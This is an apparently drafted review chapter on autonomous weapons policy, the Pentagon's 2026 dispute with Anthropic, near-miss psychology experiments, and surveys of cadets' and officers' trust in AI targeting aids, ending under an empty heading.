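On 9 January 2026, Hegseth told the Pentagon to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association reports that Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

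*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) covers the Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic and the prospect that the government would use the Defense Production Act. The act gives the president broad powers to direct private industry for national defence. Anthropic sued the administration in March.

The June memorandum supported the Pentagon's position on the general question. It orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to an analysis on Mondaq. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that companies need prior approval to disable or change an AI system that the armed forces depend on.

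The dispute did not arise from a close call. Horowitz told Schneider that, as far as he knew, the Pentagon had not asked Anthropic to build autonomous weapons with large language models, and that the company was worried about a future request. He agreed with Anthropic that such models were not yet reliable enough for this use, and noted that the company did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Anthropic's caution resembles the decision not to field the LOCAAS loitering weapon, because both were based on concern about possible errors.

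Horowitz criticized Anthropic for using the phrase "fully autonomous weapons" because nobody knew what the company meant by it. A ban on any weapon that selects its own targets would cover Phalanx in automatic mode, but a ban on language models in such weapons would not. Officials and companies can therefore seem to disagree about autonomy when they are talking about different weapons.

The Pentagon had a reasonable concern too. Elected governments are responsible for defence, and a supplier that can veto lawful uses of its product has some control over military operations without that responsibility. This is a reason to let the government decide, but whether a particular model is safe enough to select targets depends on testing.

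### Accidents in political argument

Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, cited the danger of friendly fire in arguing against a hasty rewrite of the directive. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would protect US troops from autonomous and semiautonomous weapons and from AI targeting recommendations. DefenseScoop (2026), which obtained the letter, described it as an attempt to make the Pentagon disclose how it was handling these risks.

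Gallego argued that if a US weapon harmed allied troops or civilians, the country hosting US forces might restrict their use of its bases or airspace. An enemy could therefore gain by tricking a hastily fielded weapon into attacking the wrong target. On this view, even a close call that killed nobody could do serious political damage.

The letter does not mention any past incident, including the loss of the three F-15Es over Kuwait three months earlier. Leaving out that loss was prudent, since the evidence pointed to a piloted Kuwaiti fighter. But because the letter is only about what might happen, we cannot tell from it how far earlier accidents influenced Gallego.

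Other critics cite errors in the war with Iran, where US forces used AI to help find targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group behind *Hands on the Trigger*, doubts that human analysts can properly check the targets that AI recommends. It cites a letter that senators sent Hegseth in March after the bombing of an Iranian school. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

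These errors concern software that advises people, whereas Directive 3000.09 mainly covers weapons. CSIS argues that this distinction is out of date because software that combines sensor data and selects targets can matter more than the drone that delivers the explosive. It wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include such software. That would bring more errors under the directive's rules, but senior officials might then have too many systems to review to examine any one weapon carefully.

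Officials usually answer such criticism by pointing to human control. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that a human is "always in the loop", but a human was also in the loop on the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*. Senator Mark Kelly, another Arizona Democrat, sought a firmer commitment in law through a defense bill amendment to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). In October the Center for American Progress urged lawmakers to put such safeguards in the final bill, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*.

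### Jamming and the example of Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has given armed forces a practical reason to want more autonomy. Ukrainian pilots steer many attack drones by radio, and Russian jamming has often cut the radio link before the drones reach their targets. Some crews use fibre-optic cable instead, but a cable can break. Horowitz told Schneider that some Ukrainian weapons can now continue an attack by themselves if they lose the data link in the last kilometre.

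Whether a drone that can attack after losing its link counts as autonomous depends on whether a person selected the target before the link failed. If the pilot picks out a tank and the drone continues towards it after the link fails, the weapon is semiautonomous, much like a homing missile. If the drone loses its link and then searches for anything that matches its library of permitted targets, it is fully autonomous. The US directive draws the same line, because it does not count choosing a type of target, such as a model of tank, as selecting a specific target.

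An example with invented numbers shows why commanders find this attractive. Suppose jamming cuts the link to 60 of every 100 drones, and every drone without a link misses. If software lets those 60 continue, and 70 percent of them hit the right target while 5 percent hit a wrong one, the result is 42 more successful attacks and three mistaken ones. A commander might accept that result on a front line with few civilians but reject it near a town or among friendly troops.

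In June, Hunder (2026) reported in *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* that pilots still flew most drones in the war, although Ukraine was already using AI to guide some of them to targets. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, expected the larger change to come from networks that analyse data from the whole front and recommend decisions to commanders. He predicted that the side with more data and a better understanding of it would gain the advantage.

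That expectation creates pressure even where there is no jamming. If one side can find and attack targets faster, the other may feel it has to remove human checks to keep up. Hall warned in 2017 that US forces might face opponents willing to automate their attacks more completely. He also saw a limit to this pressure, since troops will not use a weapon they do not trust.

### Would more autonomy be safer?

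Supporters of wider autonomy can reasonably ask how well people do the same job. Horowitz argues that a weapon that hits the intended target more reliably than a tired 18-year-old is the better one, provided someone remains responsible for using it. He adds that armed forces have strong reasons to insist on reliability because their own lives depend on it. The *Vincennes* shootdown supports his first point, since the crew misread data that the computer had recorded correctly.

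The Army left a fault in how Patriot classified targets unsolved for years. The fault mostly endangered other forces' pilots, so commanders' self-interest is not enough to get such faults fixed without independent testing.

The critics' best argument is that autonomy is most useful where its errors are hardest to stop. Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts that a weapon cut off by jamming may be useless without autonomy, but points out that nobody can then call it back. In earlier close calls, people stopped the *Gettysburg* from firing at a third aircraft and stopped an Iron Dome interceptor from hitting an Israeli F-15. They could not have done either if the weapon had already lost contact with its crew.

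The group also argues that modern AI fails differently from Patriot and Aegis. Programmers wrote the rules for the older systems, so investigators could trace an error afterwards. Machine-learning systems learn rules from examples, and they can become unreliable without warning when conditions differ from those examples. An enemy can also deliberately mislead them. If this is right, the record of older weapons may understate the danger of new ones.

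Patriot shot down a British Tornado even though people could read the rules it followed, and a system trained on many flight paths might have told the descending aircraft from a missile. The clearer disadvantage of machine learning is that errors may be harder to correct after a close call. The British board that investigated the Tornado shootdown could recommend tighter criteria for recognising a missile, but a neural network may have no single criterion to tighten. Engineers would have to retrain it and then check that they had not created new errors elsewhere.

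Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and time-critical defences would be exempt. The rule might prevent some thoughtless approvals in attacks on ground targets, but like Directive 3000.09 it would leave out the weapons with the longest record of accidents. Five seconds may also be too short to find anything out, since the Iron Dome crew that fired at machine-gun bullets in 2018 had five seconds.

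## Experiments on near misses and machine errors

When an armed force restricts a weapon after a close call, nobody can observe what the same commanders would have done if the close call hadn't happened. Experimenters therefore tell some participants, chosen at random, that a system narrowly escaped disaster, tell the others nothing, and compare the two groups' choices. Most participants have been students, members of the public or people working alone at a simulator, so the results are only indirect evidence about military leaders. But they help explain why the same close call can raise one person's trust in a weapon and lower another's.

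### Near misses that feel like successes

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, of Georgetown University, use "near miss" for an event in which chance helped to avert a failure. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), they asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had ended in success, a near miss or failure. *How to Avoid Catastrophe*, a 2011 Harvard Business Review article they wrote with Peter Madsen, describes the scenario. The manager, short of time, had skipped an investigation of a possible design flaw in an unmanned spacecraft. In one version the flaw caused no trouble. In the other two it did, and the chance position of the sun determined whether the spacecraft was lost. Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, and significantly lower after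 the failure.

Other participants ran a simulated Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive on. Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone data on failures, but gave only one group an extra paragraph about near misses, in which the rover had come through earlier storms. According to the 2011 article, a severe sandstorm was 95 percent likely and would have a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. Three quarters of the participants who had read about the near misses drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

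Driving on may have been reasonable, because a rover that has survived several storms may be tougher than its designers estimated. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation but concluded that near misses made people feel less at risk without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If commanders react the same way, one could believe an accurate report of a weapon's error rate and still feel comfortable because nothing has gone wrong so far.

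Expert knowledge does not seem to prevent this. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) studied responses to floods and storms among members of the public and specialists in risk analysis and natural disasters. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less flood insurance, and sometimes none, according to Newswise's *disaster near misses can produce sense of security*. They were also less willing to evacuate before a hurricane.

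But some near misses make people more careful. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more risk if they saw the event as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions if they saw it as one that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People are more likely to see a near miss as a disaster that almost happened if it caused visible harm. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2015) describes an experiment in which participants who learned of a harmless near miss took fewer precautions against a hurricane than those who learned of one with obvious harm or of no near miss. Learning of the harmless near miss made participants more optimistic but did not change their general appetite for risk.

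Some of the military cases fit this pattern. In 2021, an Iron Dome interceptor nearly hit an Israeli F-15. The pilots found shrapnel damage on their jet, which would make the event hard to remember as harmless. The German navy fired missiles that missed an American drone and left it undamaged, and the navy called the engagement "textbook". But the navy also had a reputation to protect, so psychology is only one possible explanation.

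People also interpret the same near miss differently. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* presents a ten-item questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures whether someone tends to see near misses as signs of weakness or of strength. The scores helped predict how respondents reacted to an imagined disaster. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?* cites some studies in which a close call made farmers more careful and others in which it made them less careful, and adds that the extra care can fade with time.

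### One close call, two conclusions

An invented example shows how much an observer's judgment of a system can depend on whether she counts losses or errors. Suppose she thinks a new air defence system is equally likely to be fragile or robust. During one deployment, a fragile system has a 90 percent chance of causing no loss, and a robust one has a 99 percent chance. The chance of misclassifying a friendly aircraft is 20 percent for a fragile system and 2 percent for a robust one. The system then misclassifies a friendly aircraft, and the crew stops the launch in time.

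If she records only "no loss", Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is fragile as

(0.50 × 0.90) / (0.50 × 0.90 + 0.50 × 0.99) ≈ 0.48

If she records "friendly aircraft misclassified", it gives

(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 0.02) ≈ 0.91

The same event lowers her belief in fragility from 50 to 48 percent in the first calculation and raises it to 91 percent in the second. The arithmetic is correct in both, but the first ignores the most informative thing she knows.

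She might object that the crew's success should also affect her estimate. That depends on how the two kinds of system behave after an error. If all losses begin with a misclassification, by the numbers above half of misclassifications end in a loss with either kind of system. Whether the aircraft survived is therefore no evidence either way, and she should remain 91 percent sure that the system is fragile. Suppose instead that crews catch nine errors in ten on a robust system but only half on a fragile one. The successful abort is then evidence of robustness, but it lowers her estimate only to about 85 percent. A commander who says after a close call that the safeguards worked may be right and still have good reason to trust the weapon less than before.

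Further experience could restore her confidence. In the original example, about 11 deployments in a row without a misclassification would bring her back to roughly even odds. A successful repair could do so sooner, because the old error would then be evidence only about the system as it was before the repair.

Few people reason this way after a close call. Dillon's *Close encounters* attributes the near-miss effect to a changed sense of danger, which comes from memory, rather than to a new estimate of how likely the event is. The calculation is therefore a standard for judging people's reactions rather than a prediction of them.

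### Watching a machine make mistakes

Research on algorithms suggests that errors can also make people too distrustful. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey report five studies in which participants watched a computer model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither. Participants then chose whether to tie their rewards to the model's future forecasts or the person's. Those who had seen the model perform, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

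This seems to contradict the near-miss experiments because the participants had seen different things. Dietvorst's participants saw the machine's errors directly, while the rover's drivers learned mainly that earlier risks had ended well. An air defence crew is often more like the rover's drivers, because it may never find out that the computer misclassified an aircraft unless the pilot complains or somebody checks the recordings. If so, errors will reduce trust mostly when an investigation or a wreck reveals them.

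People who have not seen a machine fail often rely on it too much. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which participants monitored a system with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. Participants with the aid did worse than those without it, missing events that the aid did not flag and following its advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

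Exposing people to deliberate machine failures during training is a possible remedy, with encouraging but limited results so far. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the aid fail on rare occasions during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than the others did, but still not always thoroughly enough.

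Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016) tested whether the kind of failure matters. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a similar simulation with an automatic repair system. The system worked perfectly for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and missed faults for a third. A week later, all three groups faced both kinds of failure. People who had trained with the system that missed faults were very prone to accept a wrong diagnosis. Training also left the groups with different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test.

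Patriot crews could have had the same difficulty. The missed Scud at Dhahran gave them a reason to worry about missiles the computer might overlook, but no practice in doubting it when it misidentified a friendly aircraft as a missile. If Sauer's results apply to air defence, a close call may prepare a crew mainly for another of the same kind, and perhaps only briefly. The experiments had 24 and 45 participants, too few to show how much a military crew would benefit.

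### Error rates and public support for autonomous weapons

Governments may hesitate to field a weapon that the public rejects, even though ordinary citizens do not choose its settings. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, tested how information about mistakes changes public support. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wanted to strike a suspected training camp in a village and could use either a drone whose human pilot picked the target or an autonomous drone that picked its own.

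The researchers randomly varied what respondents learned about the danger of mistaking civilians for insurgents. The study gives the first percentage below directly, and its odds ratios imply the other three:

| Risk of misidentifying civilians, according to the scenario | Share preferring the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| No figures given | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | about 13% |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | about 61% |
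| Much higher for the piloted drone | about 66% |

Support for the autonomous drone rose sharply once it was even modestly more accurate than the human pilot. A much larger advantage added little support, and the difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. About a third of respondents still preferred a human pilot even when the pilot was much more likely to hit civilians.

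The small rise from 7 to 13 percent means that respondents who had learned of the autonomous drone's mistakes were more willing to use it than people who had learned nothing, probably because they had expected worse. In a separate survey of 300 Americans, respondents guessed on average that the autonomous drone had a 55 percent risk of misidentifying its target, against 37 percent for the piloted one. News of an error can raise support for a weapon if it comes with evidence that people err just as often.

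Respondents who thought the two risks equal still tended to prefer the human pilot, so fear of mistakes did not fully explain the preference. Some wrote that only a person should decide to kill. People who worried more about human dignity were also less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many of them set that concern aside when the drone was more accurate. Telling respondents that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference.

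The study has an important gap on close calls, because no group learned that the autonomous drone was less accurate. Support could hardly have fallen much further anyway, since only 7 percent were in favour at the start. Respondents also read a percentage rather than an account of a particular near disaster. Studies of algorithm aversion suggest that a vivid story might move people more, but this experiment did not test this.

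The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann later ran an experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reported in 2026 that information about targeting risks had a similar effect in all four countries. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall.

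### Overconfidence, distrust and calibration

Horowitz's 2026 article treats trusting a technology too much and trusting it too little as stages in one sequence. He compares how effective people believe a technology is with how effective it really is, and divides its history into three periods. In the automation bias period, enthusiastic users overestimate the technology and stop looking for errors. In the trust gap period, the technology has improved but people trust it less than they should, especially if there have been accidents. In the calibrated period, knowledge and experience have brought people's beliefs into line with the technology's performance.

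Horowitz gives the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 as an example of automation bias. His example of a trust gap is the American Civil War, when leading Union generals preferred familiar muzzle-loading guns although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already mature. The delay in adopting the newer rifles probably hurt the Union Army's performance. Horowitz allows that a little too much distrust could be useful in detecting missile attacks, as a hedge against automation bias.

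Accidents can also reverse the sequence. Early failures create opposition inside an organisation to the whole technology, including the parts that work, which Horowitz calls "adoption backsliding". Kevin Fahey, the Army official who spoke about the SWORDS robots, had the same fear. Horowitz's main remedy is education. In a study with Lauren Kahn, he found that people with little knowledge or experience of AI were the most likely to trust it too much.

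The model is useful for describing a case but hard to test. Horowitz calls it notional and acknowledges that some technologies never go through a period of hype. An analyst has to know how reliable a weapon was at the time to place it in one of the periods, and armed forces rarely publish that. Patriot does not follow the order neatly, because according to Hawley the Army was cautious about automatic mode before it became overconfident.

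Horowitz also argues that armed forces can be expected to be careful before anything goes wrong, because "militaries want their systems to work". A weapon with serious safety flaws does not work well, commanders dislike giving up control, and the difficulty of testing AI thoroughly is already a major obstacle to its adoption by the US military. The rejection of the LOCAAS loitering weapon after successful tests supports his argument.

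The argument is weaker for weapons that can do their main job and still endanger their own side, as Patriot did in 2003. Whether an army fixes such a fault depends on whether its standard for a working weapon includes safety for its own forces.

Militaries may also use a system they distrust if they need it enough. Horowitz's article is mainly about nuclear weapons, and he expects a state to take more risks with AI if it doubts that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green had already made a similar argument about autonomous systems in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). By the same logic, the commander of a battery under rocket fire may trust automatic fire less after a close call but still use it.

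### From individuals to armed forces

The near-miss effect probably extends to military professionals, since NASA staff and risk experts showed it. Pilots may be susceptible too. Dolan (2019), in *Cognitive psychology research suggests pilots could be learning the wrong lessons*, reports research in which outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by how it turned out, affected how pilots saw past events. But laboratory results are a poor guide to the size of the effect in war, because nobody dies if a simulated rover breaks down, and its driver doesn't have to follow orders, fear missiles or face a board of inquiry.

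Military decisions also involve many people. The pilot who saw a missile go past his aircraft, the captain who fired it and the admiral who writes the new rules have had different experiences of the same close call. Dillon points out that researchers still need to study which view prevails when people who found a near miss reassuring decide together with people who found it alarming. In an armed force, the senior officer's view might prevail, which would give the reassuring view an advantage if that officer was far from the danger. Experiments with officers and soldiers can show how military people judge such cases, but a questionnaire that each of them answers alone doesn't show how the chain of command affects their decisions.

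The experiments also covered much shorter periods than the Patriot case. Sauer and colleagues tested their participants after a week, and in most of the other experiments people made a decision soon after reading about a near miss. The US Air Force's limits on Patriot were still in place 14 years after the shootdowns. Written rules can preserve caution long after the people who felt it have moved on, so experiments on individual memory can't be used to predict how long a military will stay cautious.

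Organisations can also correct individual bias by investigating near misses. A good inquiry gives a detailed account of what nearly happened, even when no harm was done. NASA's record suggests that this depends on leadership. Peter Madsen found that the agency recorded near misses better, and made more use of them, when its leaders backed up their talk of safety and stressed the importance of its projects, according to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*. The shuttle *Columbia* launched on its last flight in 2003, when reporting was low. Foam had broken off and struck shuttles on earlier flights without destroying one, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. This time it damaged the wing, and all seven astronauts died during re-entry.

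## Surveys and experiments with officers, cadets and soldiers

Researchers have also studied officers who may one day command armed forces, cadets, and soldiers who would work beside the weapons. Hardly any of these studies presented participants with an accident. Most measured how trust varies with a system's reliability and with human oversight. In the study closest to an air defence crew's work, cadets had to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones.

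### Identifying aircraft with an unreliable adviser

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, so the volunteers did not come only from technical subjects. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians aged 25 or younger who had attended university, part of a larger group that Horowitz and Kahn surveyed in nine countries in 2022.

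Participants compared an aircraft's wing taper, wingtips and tail with a guide and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden. In most rounds an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right.

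| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Changed their answer after advice | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Changed it when the adviser was well tested | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed it when the adviser was still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |
| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice (share of all easier rounds with an algorithm) | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed the algorithm's wrong advice (estimated share of easier rounds in which it was wrong) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
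| Rejected the algorithm's correct advice, as the researchers counted it (share of all easier rounds with an algorithm) | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets changed their answers about half as often as civilians did. The paper's summary statistics give rates of 14 percent for cadets and 23 percent for civilians, roughly double the rates behind that comparison, but the gap between the groups is similar. Cadets also paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while civilians barely did. Neither group cared much whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm.

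Kahn and colleagues regard this as evidence that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. But the researchers had randomised the advice, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other one. The cadets responded sensibly to a description, but the experiment did not test whether they would notice if it was wrong.

The better evidence for the cadets is that they followed wrong advice less often. When the algorithm was wrong, their odds of switching to its answer were about 0.39 times the civilians' odds (95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.81), after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge and opinions of AI. The cadets were also more sceptical beforehand. Those who doubted that AI is more accurate than people outnumbered those who believed it by 7 percentage points, whereas believers outnumbered doubters by 27 points among civilians.

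Skill could explain part of the difference. In the practice rounds, guessing would produce 50 percent correct answers, and the civilians got 52 percent right. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, even from an untested adviser. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. AI chatbots also became common in the three years between the two groups' tests. Kahn and colleagues think this matters little, because the task required no knowledge of AI. They suspect that West Point's training caused the difference but acknowledge that they can't prove it.

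The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. The researchers counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, so a cadet who had already answered correctly, heard the algorithm agree and kept the answer would seem to count as rejecting correct advice. The totals support this reading. The design implies that the algorithm was right in about half of the cadets' 516 easier rounds, and the researchers recorded 229 rejections of correct advice, which is nearly nine in ten of the rounds where it was right. Cadets who scored 77 percent in practice are unlikely to have disagreed with correct advice that often. So the experiment gives little support to the paper's conclusion that algorithm aversion was more common than automation bias.

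Kahn and colleagues did not tell participants about any accident, and they describe giving feedback only in the practice rounds. A cadet who took bad advice and labelled a friendly aircraft as an enemy would probably never have learned of the mistake. Researchers could use the same task to study close calls by telling half the cadets midway that the algorithm had just mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy, then seeing whether those cadets checked its later advice more carefully.

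### What makes senior officers trust a weapon

Paul Lushenko, an army officer who teaches at the US Army War College, has studied far more experienced people. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports his October 2023 experiment with officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate many of the services' future generals and admirals. Nearly 100 officers gave usable answers, according to his article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He calls them a convenience sample, not a representative one.

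Each officer read about nine imaginary AI systems that US forces used in a large war, and rated each from strong distrust to strong trust. Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the systems so he could estimate each one's separate effect on trust. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral.

| Change in the imaginary system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
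| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared human and machine control | −0.09 |
| Most civilian casualties instead of fewest | −0.31 |

Officers trusted fully autonomous systems less than systems under shared control, but on average they did not distrust them. Trust averaged 0.59 for full autonomy and 0.68 for shared control. It fell further when a fully autonomous system carried out strikes. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Officers also trusted shared control more than purely manual operation, so they did not simply want as much human involvement as possible.

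Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions. But his scenarios described technology that troops used in battle, on the ground, in the air or in space, so the answers may be better evidence about weapons than about advice to a head of government. He argues that officers probably apply similar standards at every level of war.

Civilian casualties had by far the largest effect, and they are the closest thing in this experiment to an accident. But the scenarios gave the number of casualties without specifying whether the machine had made a mistake or commanders had knowingly accepted the deaths. The experiment shows that officers trust a system less when many civilians die. It doesn't show whether they would react to a mistake that harmed nobody, because no scenario included one.

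In November 2023, Lushenko extended the experiment to nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains future officers at civilian universities. The cadets trusted the systems more than the senior officers did. They were also more willing to accept a system that misidentified targets more often, particularly if it contributed greatly to the mission.

This finding is consistent with the West Point results, because cadets can be more careful than civilians their age and still less careful than colonels. The two studies also measured different things, since Kahn and colleagues observed how cadets responded to advice, while Lushenko asked cadets how much they trusted hypothetical machines.

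### Supporting weapons they do not trust

Trust and willingness can also differ within the same person. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) describes a separate experiment at the same two colleges in the same month. Lushenko randomly assigned officers to five groups. Four read about AI that helped with either battlefield or strategic decisions, under either human or machine oversight. The fifth read a version that specified neither the type of decision nor the oversight. All the officers then rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five.

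When a machine oversaw strategic decisions, trust was 18.8 percent lower and support 18.3 percent lower than in the fifth group. When a machine oversaw battlefield decisions, support was about 6.5 percent higher than in the fifth group, and officers supported the technology significantly more than they trusted it, which Lushenko calls a "trust paradox".

In the podcast *AI, Trust, Culture, and the Military (Part 2)*, with Sparrow and Henschke, Lushenko attributes the finding to institutional pressure. He says that senior officers have been "enculturated to support capabilities they don't trust" by military leaders' message that AI will transform war and that the United States must use it to stay ahead.

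The paradox may be weaker than its name implies. An officer who expects a weapon to fail one time in five might reasonably distrust it, yet support it because crews without it fail one time in three. In Lushenko's account, officers supported AI partly for a practical reason like this, because they expected it to shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. His survey can't distinguish that judgement from pressure to agree with superiors.

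Fear of falling behind other countries is another possible reason, but Lushenko's evidence on it is mixed. In this experiment, officers who thought that foreign adoption forced the United States to follow also tended to trust the technology more. In the experiment with nine imaginary systems, telling officers that China or Russia had adopted a system did not make them trust it more. The second result is better evidence about cause because Lushenko assigned that information at random. In the first, officers who worried about an arms race may have differed from their colleagues in other ways.

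The gap between trust and support matters for any study of close calls, because a near miss could make officers trust a weapon less without changing their support for it. A survey of trust alone would then show greater caution among officers who still approved the weapon for use, while a survey of support alone might miss a loss of trust that could affect how closely crews watch the weapon. Lushenko did not tell any of the groups about a specific accident, so his results do not show which attitude an accident would change more.

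### Serving beside a machine that can kill

In *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Galliott and Wyatt report a 2019 survey in which they asked more than 800 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy whether they would deploy in a team with potentially lethal robots at four levels of autonomy. Willingness to serve alongside such weapons is different from approval of them.

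When a person controlled every function of the robot, 3.3 percent were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with it. The figure was 6 percent when the robot could carry out some programmed functions under human control. At the third level, where the robot could decide how to use force within predefined areas without direct human oversight, only 51.7 percent were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with it, and about one in six were unsure. At the fourth level, the robot set its own tasks in any environment and learned from its mistakes.

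In Galliott and Wyatt's figures, 42 percent of navy trainees, 48 percent of army trainees and 50 percent of air force trainees were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with this last robot. Weighted by group size, that is about 47 percent, which is much higher than at the other levels but not the majority they report.

The third level is the most useful for comparison with existing weapons, because a Phalanx gun in automatic mode also uses force by programmed rules within a limited area. The fourth level describes a machine with far more freedom than a weapon needs to count as fully autonomous, so a trainee could refuse to serve with it and still accept an autonomous weapon with a narrow task.

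When Galliott and Wyatt asked about risks, 86 percent of the trainees rated targeting accuracy as important, 83 percent safety and 59 percent accountability. Among possible benefits, the trainees cared most about protecting Australian forces, allies and civilians, and much less about saving money. These answers suggest that a close call involving friendly troops would concern them more than a costly technical failure.

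But the survey cannot confirm this, because it described no accident and nearly all the respondents were aged 18 to 24. Their answers reflect what they expected robots to be like. The questions also put them in the position of people the weapon might endanger, more like the pilots who feared Patriot in 2003 than the commanders who chose its settings.

Lushenko cites research by Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider on soldiers who coordinate air strikes with ground forces. The research found that these soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire, although drone operators disputed the findings.

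### How accurate is accurate enough?

Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems*, asked soldiers more directly about acceptable error. They worked for the US Army's weapons development centre and surveyed more than 130 soldiers, mostly American, between December 2023 and September 2024. Some answered online and others after live-fire exercises or mock battles.

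The researchers used four questionnaires. Eighty-eight people answered open questions about lethal autonomous weapons, and 140 rated statements about battlefield robots. Only 22 said how confident an AI system should be before a soldier acts on its output. The fourth questionnaire, a trial version with ten people, compared "weapons tight" with "weapons free", which are firing statuses that air defence crews use. That comparison is relevant to close calls, but ten people are far too few to reliably show a difference.

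Opinions about lethal autonomous weapons ranged from complete refusal to full acceptance of the machine's decisions. In the open-ended answers, soldiers wanted at least 90 percent accuracy in telling friend from enemy. Some wanted perfect identification of friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. No existing air defence system can guarantee that, so a commander who insisted on it could not use Patriot.

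Even 90 percent accuracy could be far too low in crowded airspace. If a system with that accuracy had judged each of the roughly 41,000 coalition flights over Iraq in 2003 once, it would have misidentified about 4,100. Soldiers who ask for 90 percent may be imagining a single encounter on the ground rather than weeks of friendly flights.

Soldiers who answered the smaller questionnaire on confidence set an even lower standard. On average, they wanted the AI to report 70 to 80 percent confidence before they would act. If the AI's confidence was well calibrated, one in four identifications made at 75 percent confidence would be wrong. The soldiers may have accepted this because the questions covered several stages of an attack, including some before anyone fires. People also easily confuse a system's confidence in one identification with its accuracy over many.

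The soldiers' requests for information are more useful than these thresholds. They wanted to know how a system distinguishes friend from enemy and how often it had succeeded or failed on similar missions. They also wanted independent test results, emergency stops and the chance to try the system in difficult conditions. An honest record of close calls would supply part of this information, so these soldiers would probably consider it, though the survey does not show what they would decide.

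Mezzacappa and colleagues call their findings preliminary. They admit that some questions were hard to read and that they should have distinguished more clearly between semiautonomous and fully autonomous weapons. They recommend asking about specific weapons that soldiers have used, because many of the answers were speculation. Their summary does not compare soldiers who had seen a weapon fail with those who hadn't.

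### People who have used the machines

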